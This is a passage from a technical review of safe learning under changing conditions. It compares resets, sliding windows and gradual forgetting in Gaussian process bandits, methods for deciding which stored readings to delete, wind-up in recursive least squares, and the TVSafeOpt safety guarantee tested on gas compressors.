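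The car experiment avoids this problem because the two learners differed only in their store. Iten and colleagues ran the reset version and SOMBRL six times each for 30 episodes. They did not try the window version on the car. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to 25 percent over three episodes. The best way to park at full throttle is to slide, but at quarter throttle the car has to drive in normally. The two methods earned similar rewards before the change, but the reset version did better afterward. By episode 30 it could park and SOMBRL could not.

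A rough calculation shows why the old data did so much harm. By episode 30, SOMBRL had stored 14 episodes at full throttle and 15 from after the throttle began to fall. If the throttle had fallen immediately and the model simply averaged these episodes, it would predict about 61 percent of the original acceleration, when the true figure was 25 percent. A plan based on that prediction would still rely on a slide that the car could no longer perform.

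The timing favored the reset version. It reset every 15 episodes, so it emptied the store just as the throttle started to fall and learned the new task almost entirely from new data. Iten and colleagues chose the setup to isolate the effect of deleting data, which it does well, but it doesn't show how the method would handle a change halfway between two resets, when about seven stale episodes would stay in the store until the next one. The change was also harmless, since a car with less throttle is slower. Worn tires would have been a harder test, because a slide that used to end in the parking spot might then end in a wall.

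### Resets, windows and gradual forgetting

The reset version has a direct ancestor in Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. Their learner picks one setting per round and sees its reward at once, with no states or episodes. Between rounds, the reward function keeps most of its old shape and mixes in a little of a new random function:

new f = √(1 − ε)·old f + √ε·g

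The number ε sets the drift rate. At ε = 0.01, the correlation between the current function and an earlier one falls to one half when they are about 138 rounds apart.

Bogunovic and colleagues compare regular resets with gradual forgetting, which builds exponential fading into the Gaussian process. Gradual forgetting corrects the fault described above because the model's standard deviation includes the effect of drift. With one setting, a noise variance of 1 and a starting variance of 1, the prediction's variance settles at √ε. For ε = 0.01, the standard deviation never falls below 0.32, however many readings the learner takes. Without forgetting, it would fall to 0.03 after 1,000 readings.

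In simulations averaged over 200 runs, gradual forgetting did better than resets at all three drift rates tested. The reset method lost the most just after each reset, because it had to start again with no data. Another test used two days of readings from 46 temperature sensors in an office, and the task was to pick the hottest sensor every ten minutes. A learner that kept all its data did well at first but ended up barely better than random guessing. Resets did better, and gradual forgetting did best. On highway traffic data, where each run lasted only 84 rounds, gradual forgetting did best on most days. It did about as well as keeping all the data on days when the fastest stretches of road hardly changed.

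When the learner assumed more drift than there was, regret rose only slowly. Assuming slightly too little drift did no harm, but beyond a certain point regret rose quickly. With resets, average regret was worst when the interval between resets was too short. Longer intervals hardly changed the average but made the results vary more from run to run, which matters if a single bad run can do serious harm.

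*No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Zhou and Shroff, 2021) introduced the sliding window for Gaussian processes. It replaced the random drift with a variation budget and proved the error bound with the drift term that Iten and colleagues later adapted. With both resets and windows, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4)·P^(1/4) for smooth functions when the budget P is known. Iten and colleagues' main theoretical advance is to extend the analysis from single choices to policies, where an error in predicting one state affects everything that follows.

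*Near-Optimal Algorithm for Non-Stationary Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2024) shows that this rate is not the best possible. The √p in ξ makes it worse. If the drift term were simply D, as it is for an average, the total regret from stale data would be pP, the best window would be longer, and regret would grow as T^(2/3)·P^(1/3). Besbes and colleagues found this same rate for slot machines, and Iwazaki and Takeno prove that no algorithm can beat it for very smooth functions, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, which needs to know P, reaches this rate by restarting at intervals and testing candidate settings in random order, which allows a tighter error bound.

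Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) reanalyze the 2016 random drift model in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*. For the squared exponential kernel, Bogunovic and colleagues had proved an average regret per round of order ε^(1/8) for resets and ε^(1/6) for gradual forgetting. Mandl and Kekkonen lower the rate for gradual forgetting to ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the three rates are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.10. The new rate matches the single-setting calculation above, where the standard deviation also settles at ε^(1/4).

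It does not break the limit that Iwazaki and Takeno proved, because that limit allows for changes that always push in the worst direction. The function moves by roughly √ε each round, so P/T is about √ε, and their limit of (P/T)^(1/3) per round would be ε^(1/6). But random changes partly cancel, so over n rounds the function moves by about √(nε) rather than n√ε.

Mandl and Kekkonen also simplify the algorithm. Earlier versions gave uncertainty increasing weight over time to keep the learner from becoming permanently overconfident about some setting. Gradual forgetting already prevents this, so a constant weight is enough. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with 100 runs per setting, a wide range of constant weights did better than a standard increasing one. The learner must still know ε, which must stay the same.

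### What a safety constraint would add

None of these methods for changing systems enforces a safety constraint. They maximize reward, and their uncertainty bonus is designed to steer the system to where the model's predictions are least certain.

The closest safe method, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the dynamics never change. It considers every version of the dynamics within β·s of the model's best estimate. It starts from policies already known to be safe, calculates their highest possible cost under any of these versions, and accepts a new policy only if it is similar enough to a safe one that its cost must also stay within the limit. If the dynamics are fixed, then with high probability every policy it tries is safe. If they drift, the true f can lie outside the range that ActSafe considers, and the highest cost it calculates may be too low. ActSafe also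 shares SafeOpt's weakness of never removing a policy from its safe set.

A learner that only maximizes reward can ignore the drift term when planning. Iten and colleagues show that drift adds the same amount to the possible error in every policy's predicted reward, so it doesn't affect which policy looks best. But a safety constraint compares each policy with a fixed limit, so drift can affect whether a policy meets it. Suppose the limit is a total cost of 10, and the model predicts a cost of 8 with a margin of 1 for ordinary uncertainty. The policy looks safe, but if drift could add another 3, the true cost might be 12, and the learner should reject it.

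To include the drift term, the learner would need an upper limit on D for the data it currently holds. The variation budget gives only a loose one. With P = 4 over 1,200 episodes, the average change in ten episodes is 0.03, but the budget allows the full change of 4 to happen within those ten. This hardly matters for regret, because one bad stretch is a small part of the total. But a safe learner would have to allow for a change of 4 at every moment, which might leave it with no acceptable policy. It needs a limit on how fast the system can change, and a tighter ξ than the present proofs provide.

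Resets also cause a problem for a safe learner, because emptying the store makes the model's uncertainty as large as it can be. After each reset, the learner could rely only on the policies that someone declared safe at the start, and those may have since become unsafe. A window never empties the store, and gradual forgetting never discards a reading completely, so both suit a safe learner better than the reset version that parked the car.

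## Limited memory: deciding which observations to delete

Iten and colleagues use windows and resets that delete data purely by age, because old readings mislead the model. A learner that runs for a long time also has reason to delete readings because each one it keeps slows its next decision. For this purpose, age is a less obvious criterion, since an older reading may be the only evidence about a setting, while a recent one that repeats ten others adds almost nothing.

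### What each reading costs

To predict from n readings, an exact Gaussian process calculates a weight for each one. The weights depend on each other because readings of similar settings carry partly the same information. The model therefore fills an n-by-n table with the correlations between all pairs of readings and solves n equations in n unknowns. The standard method eliminates one unknown at a time. Each of the n eliminations changes up to n² entries in the table, so the work grows as n³. Ten times as many readings take about 1,000 times as long. The table grows as n², so for 10,000 readings it has 100 million entries and fills 800 megabytes, although the readings alone would fit in one megabyte.

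A learner can add a single reading to an existing solution in about n² steps, but only while the kernel stays the same. If the learner also keeps re-estimating how smooth the function is or how fast it changes, every entry in the table changes and the calculation has to start again.

Suppose one cycle of measuring and deciding takes 0.1 seconds plus 0.1·(n/100)³ seconds of calculation, where n is the number of stored readings. A cycle then takes 0.2 seconds with 100 readings and 12.6 seconds with 500. If a machine is heating up by half a degree per second, its temperature rises 0.1 degrees between decisions in the first case and 6.3 degrees in the second. The learner with 500 readings would need a safety margin of over six degrees to cover the delay alone.

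*Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) points out that capping the number of readings also limits the computing time. It mentions several ways to stay under the cap, such as deleting the oldest reading, the one farthest from the point where the learner needs a prediction, or the one that adds the least information.

### Scoring a reading by what it changes

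*This Too Shall Pass* (Bardou, Thiran and Ranieri, 2024) introduces W-DBO, a method that deletes the readings that matter least for future predictions. W-DBO searches for the setting that optimizes a changing objective function, with no safety constraint. Its Gaussian process multiplies the usual correlation between settings by a correlation between times, so a reading loses influence as it ages.

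To score a reading, W-DBO compares the model's predictions with and without it. For one setting at one future moment, the difference is

√((μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)²)

where μ and s are the best guess and standard deviation with all the data, and μ′ and s′ are the same quantities without the reading. W-DBO combines these differences over all settings and all future times, then divides by the change that deleting the whole dataset would cause. A score of 0.01 means that losing this reading would change the predictions 1 percent as much as losing everything. The exact score takes too long to compute, so W-DBO uses upper bounds for both parts of the fraction. Their errors partly cancel.

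Suppose a learner has ten fresh readings of setting A, all equal to 2, and one fresh reading of an unrelated setting B, equal to −1. The noise variance and starting variance are 1, the starting guess is 0, and we compute the score only for the present moment. Deleting one reading of A moves the best guess there from 1.82 to 1.80 and barely changes the standard deviation, which gives a score of about 0.01. Deleting the reading of B removes all information about B and gives a score of 0.29. As the reading of B ages, its score falls, but it stays above that of a fresh reading of A until its correlation with the present drops to about 0.05. A window would have deleted the reading of B as soon as enough newer readings of A had come in.

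W-DBO limits deletions with a budget that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1 + α in each temporal lengthscale, which is roughly the time over which the objective changes noticeably. Deleting a reading with score R divides the budget by 1 + R. After each new measurement, W-DBO deletes the lowest-scoring reading if this would leave the budget at 1 or above, then recalculates the scores and repeats. With α = 1/4, the budget allows about 22 deletions per lengthscale if each deleted reading scores 0.01, but only two if each scores 0.1.

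The accuracy of the scores depends on the estimated lengthscale. If the learner overestimates the lengthscale, it scores stale readings as relevant and keeps them. *A Set Membership approach to black-box optimization for time-varying problems* (Sabug, Ruiz and Fagiano, 2023) describes a method that avoids estimating a rate of change. The learner uses new readings to adjust the uncertainty of old ones directly, and discards old readings that have become uninformative.

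### How many readings to keep

W-DBO's budget limits how fast the predictions may degrade, but it sets no maximum size for the store. Bardou and Thiran (2025), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization Without a Metronome*, derive one from a regret bound that includes computing time. If a cycle with n readings takes R(n) seconds, the i-th most recent reading is i·R(n) seconds old. Their rule chooses the n that maximizes

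k(R(n))² + k(2R(n))² + … + k(nR(n))²

where k is the correlation between the objective now and its value that many seconds ago. An extra reading adds a term to the sum, but it also lengthens every cycle, which makes all the other readings older and their terms smaller.

With the cycle times from the temperature example and a correlation of e^(−age/20), the sum is about 32 for 40 readings, 46 for 80 and 11 for 200. The best size is about 80. A learner that keeps 200 readings takes 0.9 seconds per cycle, so its oldest reading is three minutes old and provides practically no information.

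Bardou and Thiran combine this size limit with W-DBO's relevance scores in a method called BOLT. Both studies ran every method in real time on the same laptop, so methods that calculated more slowly took fewer measurements. Most of the tests used standard mathematical functions with one input acting as time. The others used the office temperature sensors that Bogunovic and colleagues had used and a simulated wireless network. Each method ran ten times per test. The table gives each method's average score across the tests, with the best method in each test scoring 0 and the worst scoring 1.

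| What the learner keeps | 12 tests (2024) | 10 tests (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with equal weight | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Everything, with older readings fading | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Everything since the last periodic reset | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| A window of calculated length | not tested | 0.23 |
| The most relevant readings, within a budget (W-DBO) | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| The most relevant readings, up to a calculated number (BOLT) | not tested | 0.04 |

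W-DBO had the lowest regret in 10 of the 12 tests in the first study. However, Bardou and colleagues had picked α = 1/4 by trying several values on 11 of those tests, and they compared W-DBO with resets but not with a window. The second study included a window, which did about as well as W-DBO. Choosing how many readings to keep therefore seems to help about as much as choosing which ones, and BOLT gains by doing both. Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable because each score depends on which other methods were tested.

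Some individual tests differed from the averages. In the second study, the window beat both relevance-based methods on two of the ten tests. One was Eggholder, a function that changes quickly, where the newest readings are nearly always the most useful. Calculation added little to the cycle time in the two tests where each measurement took eight seconds, and nearly all the methods did equally well on one of them. When measurements are this slow, a learner gains little speed by deleting data, though it may still need to discount stale readings.

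### A window that sets its own length

Unlike W-DBO and BOLT, the method in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) looks for a moment when the environment changed. It does this by testing longer and longer windows. At each step, it calculates the best decision for several windows and checks how well each longer window's decision would have performed on the data in every shorter one. If that decision would have done much worse on any shorter window than that window's own best decision, the environment has probably changed, and the method rejects the longer window. It then uses the longest window that passes every test.

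When the task is to estimate an average, this means comparing averages. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the average over a longer window is allowed to differ from the average over the last i readings by at most 3/√i. The true value was 5 until eight readings ago and has been 2 since.

| Window | Average | Difference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.12 |
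| 4 | 2.1 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 4.25 | 0.53 |

The eight-reading window passes because its average is within 0.3 of the average of every shorter window. The 16-reading window fails because its average differs from the eight-reading average by 1.5, more than the 1.06 allowed. The 32-reading window fails by even more. The learner therefore uses eight readings, and in the more efficient version of the method it deletes everything older. This version doubles the window length each time, so it has few windows to test even when the history is long.

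The method needs no variation budget. Its regret depends on the number of nearly stable stretches in the run, meaning stretches in which the best decision moves by less than the statistical error. This number can measure difficulty much better than total movement does. If the best decision alternates between two values 0.01 apart for 10,000 rounds, the movements add up to 100, but the whole run counts as a single stretch. Huang and Wang prove that, for a given number of stretches, no method can improve on this regret by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

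Huang and Wang tested the method on daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, where it did about as well as the best fixed window they tried, which was 30 days. They also used it to decide how many nurses to schedule, based on weekly emergency visits in New York City from 2019 to 2023. There its costs were 3 to 64 percent lower than those of the fixed windows. The user must still tune a constant that scales the allowed differences. Huang and Wang set it to 10 for electricity, 5 for the hospitals, and 0.3 and 0.5 in simulations.

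For a safe learner, the larger problem is the delay in detecting small drops. The test needs about 9/Δ² new readings to detect a drop of Δ times the noise level, or 36 readings if the drop is half the noise level. If a safety margin falls by that much after 1,000 stable readings, the test will usually still accept the long window ten readings later. The estimate is then too high by about 0.5 times the noise level, while its calculated standard error is only 0.03 times the noise level. Huang and Wang's theory limits the error to roughly that of an ideal window, but the learner doesn't know how long the ideal window is, so it can't turn this limit into a confidence bound.

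The method also requires unusually complete feedback, covering even the options the learner didn't choose. A hospital can get this because, once a week is over, it knows how many patients came and can calculate what any number of nurses would have cost. But a learner that tries one electrode placement learns only about that placement. Huang and Wang leave this harder case to future work.

### Exponential forgetting and wind-up

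Engineers often avoid storing readings at all. In recursive least squares, a standard way to estimate the parameters of a linear model, the learner stores only its current estimates and their uncertainty, and updates both with each reading. The memory it needs and its computing time per reading depend on the number of parameters and stay the same however long it runs.

To follow a changing system, the learner uses exponential fading, also called exponential forgetting, which multiplies the weight of every past reading by λ at each step. With λ = 0.98, a reading keeps 36 percent of its original weight after 50 steps and 13 percent after 100. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) = 50, so engineers say the memory is about 50 readings long. But older readings still carry some weight, and the resulting average has the same noise and lag as an equally weighted average of the last 99 readings.

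Exponential forgetting works well as long as informative data keep arriving for every parameter, a condition called persistent excitation. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that without this condition the estimator can suffer from wind-up, in which old information fades with nothing to replace it and the stored uncertainty keeps growing.

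Consider a car that learns how strong its brakes are. The deceleration is θ·p plus noise, where p is the brake pressure from 0 to 1 and θ is the unknown strength. The learner stores its estimate of θ and a number I, the amount of information behind it. Each step, it updates them as follows:

I ← λI + p²

θ ← θ + (p/I)·(measured deceleration − θp)

With a noise variance of 1, the variance of the estimate is 1/I. If the car brakes fully at every step, I settles at 50. If the car then brakes lightly (p = 0.1), a measurement error of 1 m/s² moves the estimate by only 0.002.

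Suppose the car drives so cautiously that it never brakes. I shrinks by 2 percent per step. After 100 steps, the variance is 7.5 times as large and the standard deviation 2.7 times as large. The same light touch would then move the estimate by 0.015, which is still harmless. After 500 steps, the variance has grown about 24,000-fold, and the same touch moves the estimate by 8.3. If the true strength is 10, a single noisy reading can raise the estimate to 18, and the predicted stopping distance would then be just over half of what the car needs.

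If a safe learner avoids every setting it is unsure about, it gets no data there, so its uncertainty grows and it has to avoid even more settings. The gradual forgetting method of Bogunovic and colleagues also adds uncertainty over time, but only until the model returns to its starting variance.

Another remedy is to forget selectively. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) and *SIFt-RLS* (2024) discount old information only about the combinations of parameters that new data cover. In the example, the learner would keep its estimate of the brakes, and its confidence in that estimate, until the car brakes again. This prevents the violent correction, but if the brakes wear down in the meantime, the learner is confident in an outdated estimate. Without data on the brakes, its stated uncertainty depends entirely on how fast the designer assumes brakes can change.

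### Deleting a warning

Deleting an unsafe reading can make a safe learner less cautious, even though it increases uncertainty. Suppose readings must stay above 0, and the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is e^(−d²/2). The model starts with a guess of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner has measured 3 at setting 0 and −1 at setting 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.01, and is considering setting 1.

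| Data | Best guess at setting 1 | Standard deviation | Lower bound (two standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| Bad reading deleted | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With both readings, the learner excludes setting 1 from the safe set. Without the bad reading, its uncertainty about setting 1 more than doubles, but its best guess rises by even more, so it adds setting 1 to the safe set.

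Near-accidents are especially easy to lose this way. They are rare, and a careful learner doesn't repeat them, so a window eventually drops the only record. W-DBO would keep an isolated reading longer, as in the example with settings A and B. But its score gives a change in the predictions the same weight whether it happens at the safety limit or far from it, and W-DBO also deletes the reading once it is old enough.

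A newer rule for safe controllers favors isolated readings more strongly. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2025) describes a safety filter, which changes a requested action if it might take the system past a limit. The filter uses a Gaussian process with 100 readings. A new reading arrives every millisecond, so keeping only the latest 100 would cover just a tenth of a second. The filter instead keeps 50 readings near the current state and 50 from elsewhere. At each update, it moves the reading with the least influence on the current prediction from the first group to the second, then deletes the reading in the second group that is most strongly correlated with the other stored readings. Updating the previous solution instead of recomputing it reduces the computation from order n³ to order n², where n is the number of readings.

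In simulations of a pendulum and a wheeled robot, the system stayed within its limits with both this updated model and a fixed, very cautious error bound, but it performed better with the updated model. With the fixed bound, the filter constantly interfered with the robot. The robot reached its goals only when both the filter and the requested actions used the updated model.

This rule would tend to protect the record of a near-accident in a rarely visited state. However, it does not depend on a reading's age, and the safety proof assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics never changes. If that part did change, the isolated readings that the rule keeps longest would be the most likely to be out of date.

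Another option is to explicitly protect some observations from deletion. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) does this for the stored notes of AI agents in medicine. A classifier scores how safe each memory is to forget, and the agent deletes only those above a very strict threshold. At that threshold it removed 2.3 percent of the store and lost 0.3 percent of the memories marked "never forget", but it also kept about 84 percent of what it could safely have deleted. A language model assigned the labels. The method's formal guarantee limits the average loss to 1 percent across all types of memory, including those that are harmless to lose. If only 5 percent of types were critical, the agent could still lose a fifth of them within that limit.

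Protecting warnings from deletion is risky if they stay in the model. In the example above, the bad reading at 1.5 lowers the estimate at setting 1 but raises it on the other side. At setting −1, the lower bound is 0.57 with the bad reading and 0.21 without it, because the model infers a slope from the two readings and extends it. That slope is out of date if the bad reading is. It would be safer to keep near-accidents in a separate list of forbidden settings, which can rule settings out but never make others look better. If conditions then improve, the system misses some reward until someone reviews the outdated warning.

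### When old conditions return

Deletion also discards useful data when conditions repeat. A learner with λ = 0.98 that returns to an earlier state after 1,000 steps gives its old readings about two billionths of their original weight, so it has to relearn that state from scratch. Huang and Wang's efficient version likewise deletes everything from before a detected change, even if the change is the start of another flu season. Bardou and Thiran's theory assumes that correlation fades with time, which rules out a strictly repeating pattern. A kernel that includes the season could give a reading from last winter a high score this winter, but only if the designer knows the cycle in advance.

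Using readings in a model takes far more computing resources than storing them, so a learner can remove readings from its model without erasing them. It could archive them by condition and reload a set when new readings match it. But a safe learner would have to treat the archived data as stale until enough new readings had confirmed the match, since last winter's settings may not suit a machine after another year of wear.

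## Gas compressors: widening the safety margin as time passes

A safe learner can also keep its old readings and rely on them less as they age. Li and colleagues' search method, TVSafeOpt, does this by extending SafeOpt with a limit on how much any reward or safety value can change in one time step. At every step, the learner widens each setting's range of possible values by that limit. A setting it stops checking eventually drops out of the safe set. In a simulated station of three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt accepted far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt but ran the station less efficiently.

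### How TVSafeOpt works

As in W-DBO, the Gaussian process treats time as another input, so readings lose influence as they age.

The designer supplies two limits. Lx is SafeOpt's cap on how steeply a value can change between neighboring settings. L(t) is the most that any value can change between step t and step t + 1. It may differ from step to step, but it has to hold for every setting and for both the reward and the constraints. Each step then runs as follows.

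1. The Gaussian process gives a new range for the reward and for every constraint at each setting.
2. The learner takes the range it held one step earlier, widens it by L at both ends, and keeps only the part that overlaps with the new range.
3. It rebuilds the safe set. A setting x gets in if, for every constraint, the previous safe set contains some setting x′ for which (lower bound at x′) − Lx · (distance from x′ to x) − L(t) is at least 0.
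4. It marks the possible best choices and possible extensions, as SafeOpt does, and tries the one with the widest range.

Unlike in SafeOpt, the lower bounds can therefore fall, by up to L per step.

Suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.5, Lx is 1, and L is 0.1 at every step. Subtracting L leaves 0.4, so the setting clears everything within a distance of 0.4. If the learner gets no new information about this area, the cleared region shrinks:

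| Steps without new information | Lower bound | Distance cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 (only the setting itself) |
| 5 | 0.0 | nothing |

After four steps the margin is used up, and one step later the setting leaves the safe set, unless a neighbor with a higher bound still certifies it as safe. A new reading nearby would restore the margin, but the learner takes only one reading per step. With these numbers, it has to return to each part of the safe set about every four steps, so it can keep only a handful of separate areas in the set at once.

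A setting can be used to certify itself or others as safe on a constraint only if its lower bound for that constraint is at least L(t). If every setting in the previous safe set falls short on the same constraint, the new safe set is empty and TVSafeOpt stops. It has no backup controller, and a compressor station still has to run at some flow, so the designer must decide what the machine does next.

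### The safety guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every setting in the safe set satisfies every constraint at every step. The system may change in any pattern that stays within L(t). Besides the two limits, the theorem assumes that the seed settings are safe at the start and that the unknown functions have a norm of at most B, the same kind of norm that Iten and colleagues use.

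The proof first shows that the true value never leaves the learner's range. The value starts inside the range and can move by at most L between steps, so if the range contains it at one step, the widened range contains it at the next. With the chosen probability, the new range from the Gaussian process also contains it, so the overlap of the two ranges does too.

Now take any setting x in the safe set, and the setting x′ that cleared it. The true value at x′ is at least the lower bound there, and it can fall by at most Lx times the distance on the way to x. So

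c(x, t) ≥ (lower bound at x′) − Lx · distance ≥ L(t) ≥ 0

Safety at step t only requires the middle expression to be at least 0, so the proof leaves an extra margin of L(t). This margin keeps the setting safe at step t + 1 as well, which helps if the calculation or the machine lags by a step.

The theorem also fixes how wide the ranges from the Gaussian process have to be. They must extend √β standard deviations to either side of the best guess, where

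√β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here σ is the noise level, γ is the maximum information gain and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With σ = 0.01, γ = 50 and δ = 0.01, the second term is only about 0.1. The guarantee then depends almost entirely on B, and it is hard to see how a designer could know the norm of an unknown function.

### Finding the best setting once change stops

A second theorem covers the reward, but only for periods when neither the reward nor the constraints change. Let L̄ be the sum of L(t) over the whole run. After enough steps, TVSafeOpt finds a setting whose reward is within ε of the best it could reach from the seed if it had to keep a margin of ε + L̄ at every stage of the expansion.

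That total margin can be very large because it includes all the change that could have happened, even if none did. If L is 0.1 for 50 steps, L̄ is 5. If no safety value is ever as high as 5, the theorem guarantees only a result about as good as the best seed setting. The designer can avoid this by setting L(t) to 0 for the quiet period, but has to know in advance when that period will begin. The proof also relies on an auxiliary safe set that never shrinks. This requires the seed settings to start at least L̄ clear of their limits, a stronger condition than the theorem's stated assumptions.

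The required number of steps grows with the number of reachable settings divided by ε². With 1,000 reachable settings, a noise level of 0.01, ε = 0.1, and β and γ both set to 1, the theorem requires about 87,000 steps. The compressor simulation has 216,000 settings and runs for fewer than 100 days, with one decision a day. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a run that short.

### A moving safe region

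The first experiment is a synthetic problem with two-dimensional settings. The safe region is a disk of radius 1 whose center slides one unit along a line and back every 50 steps. In the run that Li and colleagues illustrate, the search starts from a single setting that is inside the disk at first but outside it at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt classified this setting as safe throughout. ETSafeOpt, the method of Holzapfel and colleagues that restarts when it detects a change, classified it as unsafe at step 30 but as safe at step 170. TVSafeOpt classified it as unsafe at both steps.

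Over five runs with different starting points, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained 99.99 percent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's but covered 21.0 percent less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's regret was 66.9 percent lower than SafeOpt's. ETSafeOpt had slightly lower regret than TVSafeOpt, but its safe set contained many more unsafe settings.

In this test, staying safe is much harder than maximizing reward. The disk moves, but the reward for every setting rises by 0.01 at each step, so the best setting is always the origin, which stays inside the disk. A learner that found it and stopped searching would have no further regret. The lower regret is therefore weak evidence that TVSafeOpt can follow a moving optimum.

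A valid L(t) can also exclude a large part of the disk from the safe set. In one corner of the search area, far outside the disk, the safety value changes by up to 0.38 in a step. Because L(t) must hold there too, at the fastest moment the safe set can contain only settings with a safety value of at least 0.38, which make up 62 percent of the disk. Inside the disk, no value changes by more than about 0.13 per step, so a limit that had to hold only there would leave 87 percent of the disk.

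### Three compressors

In the second experiment, three identical compressors work in parallel to raise the pressure in a gas pipeline. Each day the learner chooses a flow for each compressor to use as little power as possible. Together the flows must meet a minimum share of demand, 67 percent in the simulation. Each flow must also stay within a range that depends on the head, which is the energy the compressor adds to each kilogram of gas. If the flow is too low, the compressor can go into surge, in which gas flows backward through the machine. The compressor's maximum speed and the choking of the flow set the upper limit.

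The range of safe flows changes with conditions in the pipeline. According to the formulas in the study, a compressor can safely handle about 117 to 229 kilograms per second at a head of 120,000 joules per kilogram, but only about 129 to 214 at 150,000. The compressors also wear at different rates. One with 6 percent degradation needs about 6.4 percent more power for the same work, so the way to divide the load that uses the least power changes over time.

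Li and colleagues compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and with approximate optimization, a common engineering shortcut that replaces the curved limits with straight lines. At a head of 120,000, the straight-line limits allow flows of 114 to 240 kilograms per second. The errors are small for a single compressor, but about 29 percent of three-compressor combinations within the straight-line limits break at least one true flow limit.

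The table gives averages over five runs for the moving disk and ten for the compressors. Unsafe settings are those that a method wrongly counted as safe, whether or not it tried them.

| Comparison | Unsafe settings in the safe set | Safe region covered | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving disk: TVSafeOpt against SafeOpt | −99.99% | −21.0% | −66.9% |
| Moving disk: ETSafeOpt against SafeOpt | −84.4% | −30.9% | −73.6% |
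| Compressors: TVSafeOpt against SafeOpt | −70.4% | −39.3% | +42.1% |
| Compressors: SafeOpt against approximate optimization | −89.2% | −35.7% | +95.8% |
| Compressors: TVSafeOpt against approximate optimization | −96.8% | −61.0% | +178.3% |

On the compressors, each gain in safety came with a loss of coverage and reward. TVSafeOpt had the fewest unsafe settings, but its regret was nearly 2.8 times that of approximate optimization. Li and colleagues attribute the higher regret to the method's smaller safe set and to large changes in the reward between steps. They note that a tighter limit on the rate of change would reduce these losses. Their conclusion that the method "ensures safety" in this study is too strong, because some unsafe settings remained.

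The regret figures probably overstate how much performance is lost to caution. Within the operating range, less flow takes less power, so a method that wrongly accepts too low a flow can appear efficient. Approximate optimization also has information that SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt lack. Its straight-line approximations use the current head, while the other two methods must infer the limits from one reading a day.

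### The version without the two limits

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lx and L(t) are hard to estimate for a real machine. In an appendix, they describe a version of their method that drops both from the safe-set rule and accepts any setting whose current lower bounds are all at least 0. The experiments very probably used this version. The description of the experiments gives the kernels, the noise and the grids but no values for Lx or L(t), and the checklist published with the study refers to the appendix for "modifications necessary for practical implementation".

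If so, the safety theorem as stated doesn't cover the experiments, but part of its proof still applies. If B is correct and the Gaussian process's ranges extend √β standard deviations, they contain the true values, so a setting whose lower bounds are at least 0 is safe. This version relies on the model alone to account for change.

The model widens the safety margin through the lengthscale ℓ of its time kernel, which sets how quickly the correlation between readings fades. In the moving-disk test, ℓ was 15 steps for the safety constraint. After one nearly exact reading of 0.5, a lower bound two standard deviations below the best guess falls below 0 in four steps. With the compressors' ℓ of 80 days, the same drop takes 20 days.

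The kernel therefore still limits the rate of change, but only implicitly. A function with norm B can change by at most about B/ℓ per step. With B = 1 and ℓ = 80, the compressors' flow limits could move by at most 2.5 kilograms per second per day. For the demand constraint, where ℓ was 70, demand could change by about 4. The actual changes seem to have been larger. Li and colleagues left ETSafeOpt out of the compressor test because the changes kept setting off its trigger, which soon emptied its safe set. A larger B would allow faster change but also require wider ranges.

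For the moving disk, the ranges have to extend more than 12 standard deviations. The safety value drops to −12.4 in one corner of the search area, and under this kernel a function's norm is at least its largest absolute value, so B must be at least 12.4. The study doesn't report the multiplier it used.

A kernel that allows for too little change makes the ranges too narrow, and the calculated uncertainty does not reveal the mistake. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on such model settings and cites earlier work in which badly chosen settings led to violations.

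### Measuring what has changed

Head and demand at a compressor station rise and fall, so elapsed time is a poor guide to the station's state. If a learner can measure the condition that affects safety, it can predict safety from the setting and that condition together. An old reading then becomes useful again whenever the condition it was taken under returns.

*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a rotational drive, a motorized axis used in industrial machines. The method tunes three constants of the drive's controller to minimize the average position error, with limits on vibration and on the largest position error. It builds on GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt in which an ordinary search method proposes a setting and the learner takes extra safe measurements only if it needs them to find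 out whether the proposal is safe.

To handle change, they gave the model a task parameter, a number that describes the current condition. They also repeated three of the four tests without this parameter.

| What changed | What served as the task parameter | Violations with it | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the drive's inertia doubled, then returned to normal | noise in the speed signal | none | yes |
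| Simulation: damping rose steadily, by 30% over 300 trials | time | none | yes |
| Real drive: a controller constant switched between several values | the constant itself | none | yes, mostly of the position-error limit |
| Real drive: elastic bands around the axis added friction | average torque | none | not tested |

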